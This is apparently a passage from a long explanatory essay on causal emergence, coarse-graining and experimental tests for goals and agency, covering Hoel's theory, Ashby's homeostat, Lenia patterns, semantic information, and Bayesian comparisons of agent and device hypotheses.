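Hoel replies that the weights represent the alternatives one wants to compare, so they should not come from how often each state occurs. For example, if a component copies its own value and has always been at 1, observation alone could not show that being at 1 is necessary for staying at 1, because that depends on what would have happened at 0. This is a good reason to intervene, but not to give every state the same weight at every scale, and the gain comes from that equal weighting.

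Causal Emergence 2.0 replaces effective information with a theory based on two more basic ideas. A cause is *sufficient* to the extent that its effect reliably follows, and *necessary* to the extent that the effect would not occur without it. Averaging information-based measures of sufficiency and necessity over the whole system gives a score equal to the share in the table's last column. Hoel still uses uniform weights, but changing them no longer removes the gain. With matching weights, the two groups score twice as high as the four states.

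However, the remaining gain comes from dividing by log₂ of the number of states. The four-state level scores lower because it includes distinctions that don't affect what happens next. This is a good reason to prefer the coarser description, but it does not show that the groups cause anything the four states don't. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson similarly finds little in one of Hoel's earlier essays that an orthodox reductionist would reject.

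The new theory also divides the gain among several scales instead of selecting one. Before reducing the four states to two groups, we can merge just two of the three scattering states. The score rises from 0.41 to 0.58 and then to 1, so the middle scale contributes 0.17 and the top one 0.42. Merging any other two of the three would give the same scores, so the middle scale in this example does not correspond to any real structure. A follow-up paper, *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025), explains how hierarchies of contributing scales arise. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), the version of the theory published in the journal *Patterns*, describes such scales as contributing irreducibly. On his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel suggests that free will requires psychological scales to contribute most. He offers this only as a necessary condition, and even the four-state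 system gets more of its gain from the top scale than from the middle one.

Practical limits on intervention may be a better basis for choosing the weights. Rosas and colleagues point out that it is nearly impossible to change the momentum of a particular molecule in a glass of water, but easy to warm the whole glass. An organism can set only coarse variables, so coarse interventions are the relevant ones for explaining how it controls its surroundings. The weights then depend on what the organism can do, so they can't by themselves show that it is an agent.

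### Slow variables and distant information

A few variables are often enough because the others change faster and simply follow them. The physicist Hermann Haken called this the *slaving principle*. Near the point at which a new pattern forms, a few slow variables, which he called *order parameters*, determine the values of many fast ones. A system with one variable of each kind shows how this works:

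dx/dt = 0.1x − xy

dy/dt = −10y + x²

After a disturbance, y recovers within a few tenths of a unit of time, while x barely changes. So y stays close to x²/10, and putting that value into the first equation gives dx/dt = 0.1x − 0.1x³, which no longer contains y. From any small positive value, x grows to 1 and stays there. In the heated layer of liquid described earlier, x corresponds to the strength of the rolling motion and y to many smaller movements in the liquid. The reduced equation is an approximation that fails when x and y change at similar rates.

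John Wentworth starts from distance instead of speed. He asks which facts about one part of the world still make a difference far away, when every influence has to pass through what lies between. Suppose a row of people pass along a two-bit message. Each person miscopies the first bit one time in ten but always copies the second correctly. After one step, the first bit provides 0.53 bits of information about the original. After ten steps, it provides about 0.008 bits, while the second still provides a full bit. Wentworth shows that, over a long enough distance, information survives only in quantities that pass from step to step with practically no loss.

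Wentworth's standard illustration is a gas. Collisions soon scramble the molecules' earlier positions, at least for any observer with limited precision, but they preserve the total energy and the number of molecules. These quantities are what matter to a distant observer. Wentworth hopes that this explains why different observers arrive at the same concepts, which would make the choice of scale less arbitrary. But the result concerns very long distances, and organisms also use information that does not last. To find food, for example, *E. coli* needs the record held in the methylation of its receptors, which covers only the past few seconds.

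### When the parts do the coarse-graining

In all the methods above, an observer chooses the macroscopic variables. Jessica Flack of the Santa Fe Institute has proposed that the parts of living systems also coarse-grain their surroundings and act on the result. Her main example is the pigtailed macaque. A macaque that has learned it will probably lose fights to another signals submission by baring its teeth at that animal in peaceful moments. The signals an animal receives from the rest of the group reflect many past fights and change much more slowly than the outcomes of single fights. Other macaques can use these signals to judge its power without fighting it. The group's power structure is a macroscopic variable that the members themselves estimate and respond to.

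Horibe and Suzuki make this idea, *internal coarse-graining*, part of their definition of agency. They distinguish the variables that a system produces for itself from those an observer uses to describe it. In cell signalling, for example, an enormous number of molecular complexes are possible, but the reactions between them depend on only some of their features. Differences that don't affect any reaction don't matter to the cell, even if an observer could detect them. In a simple case, the motors of *E. coli* respond to how much phosphorylated CheY reaches them, regardless of which receptors caused it. An experimenter could therefore test the coarse-graining by changing which receptors have bound food while keeping the amount of phosphorylated CheY the same.

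Horibe and Suzuki also require the coarse variables to constrain the parts in return. *E. coli* reduces the activity of its respiration genes when the temperature rises, because in its usual habitats oxygen soon becomes scarce after warming. When experimenters reversed this relationship between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki see this as evidence that the constraint comes from the cell's organization and not directly from physical law, although the evolution of a population is weak evidence about what any one cell regulates.

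Horibe and Suzuki compare several systems on both requirements. A rolling stone meets neither. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data, coarse-grains its input but has no loop by which the result constrains its parts. The Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine, has the loop, but they say it does no coarse-graining because the angle of its arms acts directly on the steam valve. This last claim is doubtful, because the angle depends on the engine's speed, which averages over the impacts of countless steam molecules. If that does not count as coarse-graining, it is unclear why the bacterial motor's response to an amount of CheY should count.

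### Downward causation

*Downward causation* means the influence of a whole on its parts, and the term covers claims of very different strength. Horibe and Suzuki use it in a weak sense, in which the whole limits what its parts can do without adding any new physical force. A cell membrane does this when it keeps reacting molecules together.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) offer a measure on which, roughly, a macroscopic variable causes changes downwards if it predicts some part's next state better than the parts do one at a time. This condition is easy to satisfy. In the cellular automaton Rule 150, let V record whether an odd number of three neighbouring cells are live. V predicts the middle cell's next state perfectly, while each of the three cells alone provides no information about it. But V is simply the input to the rule for that cell, so the measure has detected only that the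 three cells act jointly. Barnett and Seth instead compare the macroscopic variable with the complete microscopic state. On their measure, no coarse-graining adds information about the parts, which they interpret as the absence of downward causation.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* rejects such measures as a way of establishing causes, because no one can change a coarse-grained variable while leaving its parts as they are. For example, an experimenter cannot alter an EEG without altering the neural activity it sums up, so no experiment can isolate the EEG's effect on the neurons. The paper concludes that a single coarse-graining cannot act on the parts it summarizes.

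The paper's alternative uses several coarse-grainings and a sequence of indices that determines how the system combines them. The combined value depends on the parts, but according to the paper, the sequence of indices does not, so it can follow its own laws. Feedback then adjusts the parts to match the combination specified by the indices. However, a physical system has to store the current index somewhere. A complete microscopic description would include that memory, so the index would depend on the parts after all. The proposal does describe a useful kind of control, in which slowly changing settings direct faster processes, but this control is compatible with weak emergence.

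### Autonomy and unpredictability

Another approach links agency to the limits of prediction. A process is *computationally irreducible* if no method of finding out what it will do is much faster than running it step by step. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that autonomy requires such processes. He defines an autonomous system by three conditions: its internal state does not depend only on its present input, it generates actions from that state, and it both senses and changes its environment. He argues that any such system able to pursue arbitrary goals can carry out any computation a computer can. Some questions about its future are therefore undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly in every case.

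The proof does not fully support the conclusion. It assumes that the system's internal rule can match that of a universal computer, with the environment serving as memory, so it shows that some systems meeting the definition are universal, but not that all are. A thermostat that switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C seems to meet all three conditions with only two internal states, and its behaviour is easy to predict. The requirement to pursue arbitrary goals would exclude the thermostat, but also most organisms. Irreducibility is not a sign of agency either. Rule 110, a one-dimensional cellular automaton, is universal, and Azadi cites it as irreducible, but nobody considers it an agent.

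Unpredictability also depends on scale. In 2004, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that irreducible cellular automata, including one known to be universal, can have coarse-grainings that are easy to predict. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, sampled the blocks only every few steps, and searched for a simple rule that described exactly how the blocks changed.

Rule 146 is a good example, because it produces irregular patterns from most starting rows. A cell becomes live if it and both its neighbours are live, or if it is dead and exactly one neighbour is live. We can divide the row into blocks of three, look at every third step, and call a block "on" if all its cells are live. Three live cells in a row can come only from five one step earlier, which can come only from seven, which can come only from nine. A block is therefore on only if it and both neighbouring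 blocks were on at the previous look, so every stretch of on blocks shrinks by one at each end. This prediction is exact but leaves out almost everything of interest. From a random start, one block in eight is on, and at the next look only about one in 512.

An agent can be predictable at one scale and unpredictable at another. Noise in the cell makes it hard to predict when a bacterium will next tumble, but the bacterium's average drift up a gradient is easy to calculate.

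### Good variables without goals

Finding even an ideal macroscopic variable does not show that a system has goals. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) reports positive tests for emergence in a group of random walkers, which are particles that move by chance. One of the group's macroscopic variables moved like a single free random walker, and for large groups it counted as both emergent and causally decoupled from the individual walkers.

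The gas in two chambers comes closer to looking like an agent. The number of molecules on the left follows its own exact law and drifts towards half the total from any starting point. If an experimenter pushes ten molecules across, the number drifts back. But each molecule's chance of moving does not depend on where the others are, so no molecule responds to the number on either side. Heated liquid is harder to dismiss because its small movements do follow the strength of the large rolls, but the rolls do nothing to maintain the heating that drives them.

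Animals that counted one another and moved to even out their numbers at two feeding sites would follow the same law as the gas, provided that they moved with the same probabilities as the molecules. Someone who knew the law perfectly could not tell from it which of the two systems it described.

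## Testing for goals by disturbing the system

The gas and the counting animals obey the same law but would respond differently to interference. If ten convincing dummies appeared at one feeding site, some of the animals there would leave for the other site. Ten beads glued inside one chamber would not change any gas molecule's chance of moving. Neither addition changes the real number of animals or molecules, so the test would show that only the animals respond to how many there seem to be.

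Disturbing a system can reveal whether it has a goal, because a system with a goal should reach the same end by other means when something blocks its usual path. William James gave the classic illustration in 1890. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone holds a card in between, they press against the card and stay there. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo finds a way over or round it.

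### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could reach the same end by new means. Each of its four units had a magnet on a pivot and sent out a current that depended on the magnet's position. The currents arriving at a unit turned its magnet. Some connections passed through a switch with 25 positions, which set the strength and direction of the current using values Ashby took from a table of random numbers.

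The magnets' positions were the machine's essential variables. If a magnet stayed too far from the centre, its unit's switch moved to another position every few seconds until the magnet came back. The four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations, and the machine did not calculate which one would work.

When Ashby pushed a magnet aside, the magnets moved and then settled back without any switch changing. When he reversed a connection, the magnets could swing out to their limits, and the switches kept stepping until the machine was stable again. He also joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, which made the machine unstable until the switches reached a new combination. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, so the new settings had worked only with the fibre in place.

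A simplified version with two units shows why a reversed connection is a harder test than a push. Let x and y be the positions of the magnets, and let a and b be the strengths of the connections between them:

dx/dt = −x + ay

dy/dt = −y + bx

Both magnets return to the centre if ab is less than 1. With a = 2 and b = −1, the product is −2, so the machine recovers from any push. Reversing one connection changes a to −2 and the product to 2, so the centre is no longer an attractor and every small deviation grows. If a switch can change b, any value above −½ makes the centre stable again. A switch that picks b at random between −1 and 1 will therefore restore stability three times in four.

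Ashby called a system that can recover in this way *ultrastable*. He also saw that blind search becomes hopeless in large machines if all their parts must come right at the same time. With a thousand switches, each with an even chance of being right, and one trial a second, getting them all right at once would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, but it would take only about 11 seconds if each switch could stop as soon as it was right.

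### A census of what a glider survives

Ashby chose the limits within which the homeostat's magnets had to stay. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul call such limits extrinsic, because they come from outside the system. Intrinsic limits follow from the system's own organization. A glider, for example, ceases to exist when its network of processes stops recurring, regardless of an observer's judgment.

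Beer's earlier paper, *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, examines which perturbations a glider can survive. A glider alternates between two basic shapes, the "wedge" and the "rocket", from step to step. Beer placed each shape in all 2²⁴ possible surroundings, left the rest of the grid empty, and checked whether a glider was still there one step later.

| Result after one step | Wedge | Rocket |
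|---|---|---|
| Glider continues as if undisturbed | 8,320 | 15,456 |
| Glider keeps its direction but is a step ahead in its cycle | 21,112 | 0 |
| Glider reverses direction | 43,008 | 0 |
| Glider turns by a right angle | 0 | 7,040 |
| All survivals | 72,440 | 22,496 |
| Share of arrangements survived | 0.43% | 0.13% |

Beer and colleagues later let the next ring of cells vary as well. By their count, only about 0.13% of all arrangements with a glider at the centre still contain a glider one step later.

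These percentages make the glider look more fragile than it usually is, because they weight every arrangement equally and most arrangements have about half the cells live. If each of the 24 surrounding cells had only a 3% chance of being live, independently of the others, all of them would be dead nearly half the time, and the glider would continue undisturbed.

When the wedge survives, it usually reverses direction. The census covers single steps, so it does not show whether this is a retreat that helps the glider survive what comes next. Beer wanted to map the glider's "cognitive domain" rather than test for goals. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used that term for all the interactions that a self-producing system can undergo without ceasing to exist, and a system needs no goal to survive in this sense.

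### Lenia patterns and blind regions

Cool and colleagues tested whether patterns in Lenia turn away from trouble. They made parts of the grid "blind", so that no cell could get information from them. Near a blind region, a cell's potential is the weighted sum of the neighbours it can still detect, divided by their share of the total weight. For example, if a blind region covers 40% of a cell's weights and the remaining neighbours contribute 0.09, the cell's potential is 0.09/0.6 = 0.15.

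Cool and colleagues placed four kinds of moving pattern at the centre of ten environments, each with a different layout of blind regions. They started each pattern in 360 directions, for a total of 14,400 runs of 2,000 steps each. They judged whether a pattern had recovered from a disturbance by comparing its cell values with those in 5,400 snapshots of undisturbed patterns.

Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from blind regions, though no part of the rule was designed to make them do so. Orbium, which survived longest on average, travelled straight until its cells' neighbourhoods began to overlap a blind region, then turned away, more sharply the closer it came. K6s often skirted the edge of a region instead. K4s sometimes met one head-on, collapsed into an oscillating shape and re-formed moving the other way, but S1s usually died on contact. Cool and colleagues call the avoidance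 "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown.

To find the cause, they put a permanent blind patch of three by three cells at each point of each pattern's body in turn. They recorded how distorted the pattern became, how long it took to recover and how far its heading changed:

- A patch on the right flank turned the pattern left, and a patch on the left flank turned it right.
- The points that produced large turns lay beside points where a patch killed the pattern or changed it beyond recovery.
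- Large turns came only with long, distorted recoveries, although many such recoveries produced little turning.

The layout of these points explains the differences between patterns. Orbium's lethal area is a thin strip at the centre of its leading edge that widens into its core. The areas that make it turn lie in front, so it usually begins to turn before a blind region reaches the lethal area. A patch almost anywhere along the front of S1s kills it before it can turn. No patch killed K6s or turned it much.

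Cool and colleagues explain this in terms of attractors. Lenia's rule is the same in every direction, so Orbium is equally stable whichever way it heads, and nothing pulls it back to its old heading after a disturbance. Its shape returns to normal, but its heading may not. They interpret this as the pattern giving up its heading to keep its form, which may be its more basic goal. They add that the turn did not have to be in the helpful direction, since the same kind of attractor could have sent a pattern towards the blind region.

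The experiment doesn't fully support the name "fear of the unknown". A blind region hides information, but it also changes how nearby cells grow and can destroy a pattern. Avoiding it could therefore be an ordinary response to damage, and Cool and colleagues compare this avoidance to an amoeba avoiding harm.

### Detours in a sorting program

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for detours in programs that sort numbers. Normally, one procedure controls the whole list. Zhang and colleagues instead had each number apply a sorting rule itself, and they made some numbers unable to move normally. The self-sorting lists coped with these faults better than ordinary programs did. They also sometimes became less ordered before becoming more ordered, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a way of getting round a defect.

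Whether a list is making a detour can depend on how we measure order. Suppose that neighbours swap places whenever the larger number comes first, and that the list is 2, 4, 1, 3. Two of its three neighbouring pairs are in order. After the 4 and the 1 swap, the list is 2, 1, 4, 3, and only one is, which looks like a step backwards. But if we count every pair in the list, not just neighbours, the number in the wrong order has fallen from three to two. Every swap lowers that number by one, so on this measure the list never makes a detour. Comparing lists with more and fewer defects is a better test, since a detour round a defect should not happen when there is no defect.

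### Infants and a mobile

Experiments on human infants can test whether a system responds to the effects of its own actions. Kelso's *On the Self-Organizing Origins of Agency* reinterprets work that Carolyn Rovee-Collier and her colleagues began in the 1960s. They tied a ribbon from the ankle of a three- or four-month-old to a mobile hanging above the cot. In Kelso's outline, the infant's kicks have no effect on the mobile for the first five minutes. For the next 15 minutes, the ribbon makes the mobile move with each kick, and for the last seven, the kicks again have no effect.

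Within a few minutes of coupling, the infants kicked three or four times as often as control infants, who received the same sights, sounds and sensations but did not cause them. The mobile's movement alone therefore could not explain the increase. After uncoupling, the infants kept kicking, but less and less often.

Kelso argues that the infant suddenly discovers that it can make things happen. His use of "agency" includes this awareness, so he would not credit a robot with agency for following the same equations. His model represents the leg and the mobile as two oscillators, and the central equation governs δ, the force driving the kicks:

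dδ/dt = ay² − kδ

Here y is the displacement of the mobile, a is the strength of the infant's response to it, and k is the rate at which the drive fades. Kicking moves the mobile, which increases the drive and so produces faster kicking. If a is too small, the kick rate changes little, but above a critical value it climbs until the fading term balances the growth. After the uncoupling, the mobile comes to rest and δ decays.

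This is positive feedback, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose by negative feedback. The model contains no target for the mobile's movement and no error signal, yet it reproduces the rise and fall in kicking. So the kick rate alone can't show that the infant is trying to move the mobile. Kelso also suggests that the kicking after the uncoupling shows that the infant has learned to predict the mobile's motion, but in his model this kicking follows from the slow decay of δ. To his knowledge, nobody had recorded how the mobile moved, so his account of how the infant's and the mobile's movements become coordinated had not been tested.

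A better test is to change which action works. In 1978 Rovee-Collier and colleagues reported that three-month-olds came to kick more with the leg tied to the mobile, and that they switched legs when the experimenters moved the ribbon to the other leg. Giving each leg its own copy of Kelso's equation would not explain this, because the moving mobile would increase the drive in both legs equally. The infant must also be sensitive to which leg's kicks moved the mobile.

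### Disturbing information instead of matter

Most of the experiments so far disturbed a system's parts or its surroundings, but an experimenter can also leave both intact and disturb only the statistical correlation between them. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) uses this idea to define *semantic information* as the part of a system's information about its environment that the system needs to continue existing.

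Let X be the system's starting state and Y the environment's. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of viability and a time at which to apply it.
2. Run the system normally and record its viability at that time.
3. Choose a coarse-graining φ of the environment and scramble every finer distinction. The system's starting state then depends on the environment only through φ(Y):

   p̂(x | y) = p(x | φ(y))

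4. Run the system again from the scrambled start, and repeat for every possible φ. The amount of semantic information is the smallest mutual information I(X; φ(Y)) that leaves viability unchanged.

For example, suppose food lies to the left or right of a cell and the water is red or blue, with all four combinations equally likely. The cell starts with a correct record of both facts, which gives it two bits of information about its environment. It does not use the colour. It swims to the side where its record places the food and survives if the food is there. Viability here is the cell's probability of survival.

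| What the cell's record still matches | Bits of correlation left | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Food and colour | 2 | 1 |
| Food only | 1 | 1 |
| Colour only | 1 | ½ |
| Neither | 0 | ½ |

The cell needs only the bit about food for full viability, so it has one bit of semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the *value* of a system's information as the loss of viability when all of it is scrambled, which is ½ here. A mutant that swam away from the recorded side would also have one bit of semantic information, because scrambling that bit changes its chance of survival. But the value would be −½, which means that the mutant uses the information to its own harm. It always starves with a correct record and survives half the time with a random one.

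Survival is easy to define for this imaginary cell but not for a real one, because nobody can list all the molecular arrangements that count as a living *E. coli*. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore use low entropy as their main measure of viability. Living arrangements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so a system whose states are widely spread is unlikely to be alive. Low entropy doesn't distinguish a human from a rhinoceros, and it is necessary for survival but not sufficient.

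In one simulation, an agent starts in the middle of five places in a row and knows which one contains food. This knowledge amounts to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the far left, in the middle three or at the far right. These have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so the useful information is about 1.37 bits.

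The method also distinguishes living things from some nonliving things that persist. Rocks swapped between fields would last just as long, and hurricanes swapped between stretches of warm ocean would be about as strong an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food would be more likely to starve if we moved it to another bird's forest, because its memories would no longer match its surroundings.

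The result for hurricanes depends on which surroundings we include. Hurricanes form over warm water, so scrambling their locations across land and sea would put many over land, where they would weaken within a day or so. A hurricane's location would then count as semantic information about where the warm water is, although the hurricane does nothing to find it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that their measures depend on the starting distribution, the timescale and the boundary of the system. They suggest choosing these to maximize semantic information, which might also locate agents automatically, but they leave this for future work.

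### How much information a forager needs

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define a version of semantic information for the information a system acquires over time, as opposed to the information it starts with. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied this version to a simulated forager in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. The forager moves at a constant speed, burning fuel, and dies when its fuel runs out. It heads towards food that comes within a distance R and collects any food within a smaller distance r.

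Sowinski and colleagues added noise to the forager's sense of direction. At noise level η, the forager's heading is wrong by a random angle of up to 180η degrees either way, so each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits about the direction of the food. They ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels and measured viability by average lifetime. Average lifetime hardly changed until the noise passed a critical level, then fell steeply.

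The critical level follows from geometry. A forager that heads for food at distance R with an error of θ will pass within R sin θ of it, so it collects the food only if R sin θ is no more than r. Foragers therefore begin to miss when the largest possible error exceeds this limit:

η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

If r is half of R, the largest safe error is 30 degrees and η_c is 1/6. The forager then needs log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits from each detection, and further precision is almost useless.

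The threshold does not depend on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel. It was also the same for four ways of searching, including random walks. This agreement is less impressive because all four kinds of forager head straight for food once they detect it.

In rich surroundings the threshold disappears. A forager with a useless sensor still runs into food by chance, and its expected lifetime is

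V = (s₀/μ) / (1 − v/v*)

where s₀ is its starting fuel, μ is the rate at which it burns fuel and v is its speed. The critical speed v* is lower where food is more plentiful. At half the critical speed, a blind forager lives twice as long as its starting fuel would last. As its speed approaches v*, its expected lifetime grows without limit, so it no longer needs its sensor. A forager with a working sensor would still turn towards every piece of food it detected, exactly as before, but that information would no longer affect its survival. Semantic information therefore measures how much a system depends on what it knows, and a system can pursue something without depending on it.

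The measure can also give the wrong result for goals that conflict with survival. Information about the way to its home river helps a salmon breed, but if viability means the salmon's own survival, that information has negative value. Sowinski and colleagues say that viability in their approach comes from within the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say more cautiously that the scientist chooses the measure of viability, though they hope someone will find a way to derive it from the system's dynamics.

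### Recovery or pursuit?

A ball in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push, just as any system near a stable attractor returns to it after a small disturbance. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen proposed in 2023 that having a goal means converging to an attractor despite disturbances. He excluded the ball by requiring the system to be far from equilibrium. Cool and colleagues object that this requirement also excludes Lenia's patterns, because Lenia has no variable for energy. They suggest placing all such systems on one scale, by the shape of their basins of attraction and how freely they can vary while remaining the same system.

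However, freedom to vary does not distinguish recovery from pursuit. If someone pushes a ball at an angle up the side of a circular groove, it rolls back down and comes to rest further along. It has returned to its old height but not its old position, much as Orbium returns to its old shape but not its old heading.

Blocking the usual path is a better test than a push, but it can also give the wrong answer. If two openings connect the chambers of gas and someone closes one, the numbers of molecules in the chambers still even out, because molecules move in every direction and some will pass through the other opening. To rule out such cases, an experimenter can give the system a false cue, which changes what the system detects without moving the supposed goal. In 1973, the American control theorist William Powers published a procedure for finding out what a system controls, and it includes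 a related step. The experimenter guesses the variable, disturbs it, and looks for an action that cancels the disturbance. The experimenter then stops the system from sensing the variable, which should also stop the cancelling.

| System | After a push | When its usual means fail | After a false cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Rolls back | Stops at the barrier | Has no sensor to mislead |
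| Gas in two chambers | Evens out again | Passes through another opening | Has no sensor to mislead |
| Thermostat and heater | Room warms up again | Room stays cold if the heater breaks | Warming the sensor leaves the room cold |
| Homeostat | Magnets return | Switches step to new settings | Holding a magnet in place stops its switch from stepping |
| *E. coli* | Drifts towards food again | Tumbles take it round an obstacle | Gathers around a chemical it cannot eat |

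The homeostat and the bacterium both respond to a cue and have more than one way to reach the outcome, which is good evidence of pursuit. The thermostat responds to a false cue but has only one way to heat the room, while the gas has several routes but no cue. The homeostat is still not an agent by the stricter definitions, since Ashby built its parts and chose its limits. The evidence also does not show that pursuit differs in kind from settling into an attractor. If we count the switch positions among the homeostat's variables, every stable combination is part of an attractor of the whole machine.

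All of these tests need a guess about the goal, and two guesses may predict the same behaviour. Orbium might turn either to keep its form or to stay out of blind regions. To tell these goals apart, we need a blind region that does little harm. The small patches at the core and rear of K4s nearly meet this condition. They distorted it only slightly, and it soon regained its shape without turning sharply. If K4s avoided blindness as such, those patches should have turned it as much as the patches at its front did.

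## Testing whether goals and beliefs predict the behaviour

Two guesses about a system's goal can fit the same behaviour, and so can an explanation that mentions no goal at all. One way to choose is to ask which explanation predicts best. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built his account of belief and desire on this idea. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances:

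- **The physical stance** uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of.
- **The design stance** assumes that the thing will work as its design intends. Most people predict an alarm clock this way, without knowing what is inside it.
- **The intentional stance** treats the thing as a rational agent, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

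For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground wouldn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without looking ahead, so it only reacts to the board. But a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

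### A particle and a lamp

Bayes' rule makes such comparisons exact. Suppose that a particle on a line takes ten steps, and that a lamp stands to its left for the first five and to its right for the last five. Every step is towards the lamp. If the particle seeks the lamp and steps the right way nine times in ten, the probability of this record is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349. We can compare that with three other hypotheses:

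| Hypothesis | Probability of the record | Odds in favour of "seeks the lamp" |
|---|---|---|
| Each step is a coin toss | 0.5¹⁰ | 357 to 1 |
| It drifts left nine times in ten, wherever the lamp is | 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ | 59,049 to 1 |
| It steps towards its brighter side nine times in ten | 0.9¹⁰ | 1 to 1 |

These odds hold if we considered both hypotheses equally likely beforehand. Otherwise, we multiply them by our earlier odds. Watching for longer will not break the tie with the reflex, because the lamp's side is always the brighter side.

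A barrier can make the goal and the reflex predict different movements. Suppose the line is bent into a ring and a pane of glass blocks the shorter way to the lamp. The side facing the glass is still brighter, so the reflex would push the particle against the glass. A particle that seeks the lamp and knows about the glass should take the longer way, which starts with four steps away from the brighter side. If it takes those four steps, the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favour of the goal. If it spends four steps pushing against the glass, the odds are 6,561 to 1 in favour of the reflex.

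A longer reflex, such as "if something blocks you, turn round and keep going", could also predict the detour. But each new kind of obstacle may need another clause in the reflex, while the goal stays the same, so the evidence for a goal builds up over many different obstacles.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole families of hypotheses. They call a system a "device" if it is best described by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" if it is best described by a goal that its outputs serve. They test this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons.

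The device family is a table with 24 entries, one for each combination of what is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. Each entry starts with equal probabilities for the four moves, and these are updated from the moves the triangle makes. The agent family has four members, one for each balloon. In each, the triangle knows the map and usually takes a shortest route to that member's balloon, with some rate of error.

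In the table below, a family's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the triangle's moves, so lower is better. Each point of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring family by about 2.7.

| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, more than 200 million to 1 |
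| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device, more than 30 million to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

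The clumsy route still counts as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. But several of these results depend on which options the observer included. In the fifth row, the agent family wins only because it includes agents that change their minds; without them, it scores 92.1 and the device family wins. "Avoid walls" was not among the four goals, so the wall-follower could not have counted as an agent with that goal. The random mover counts as a device only because the comparison has no third option. A model that gave every move a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either family.

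The comparison also depends on how we write down each hypothesis. In the lamp example, suppose we don't know the particle's error rate and give every rate equal weight. "Seeks the lamp" then assigns the ten steps a probability of 1/11. A table of reflexes with one entry for each side assigns them 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, because we have to estimate each entry separately, from five steps. The steps now favour the agent hypothesis by about 3.3 to 1. But if we write the reflex as a single rule, "step towards the brighter side", it also assigns 1/11, and the two hypotheses tie again, even though nothing about the particle has changed.

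Orseau and colleagues also consider weighting every possible computer program by its length, so that no one has to choose the families by hand. But a device can then contain a program that plans. Any agent can be rewritten as a device by including that planner, which adds only a fixed length to the program, so with enough data the distinction fades. A prior that also penalizes long computations preserves the distinction, but it penalizes the computation used for planning in devices and not in agents, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalizing complicated goals more heavily.

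### Changing what actions do

If we only predict what a system actually does, we can also mistake luck for purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, but would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects.

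In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, these figures swap and the mouse should go left. They also swap if the cheese stays where it was but the ice now sends the mouse the wrong way three times in four.

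Changing the ice reveals more than moving the cheese, because a mouse that simply runs towards the smell of cheese will adapt when the cheese moves, but not when the ice reverses the effect of its steps. The same test separates the two explanations of the particle. If an experimenter swaps its motors, so that a step to the left carries it right, a fixed reflex will keep carrying it away from the lamp.

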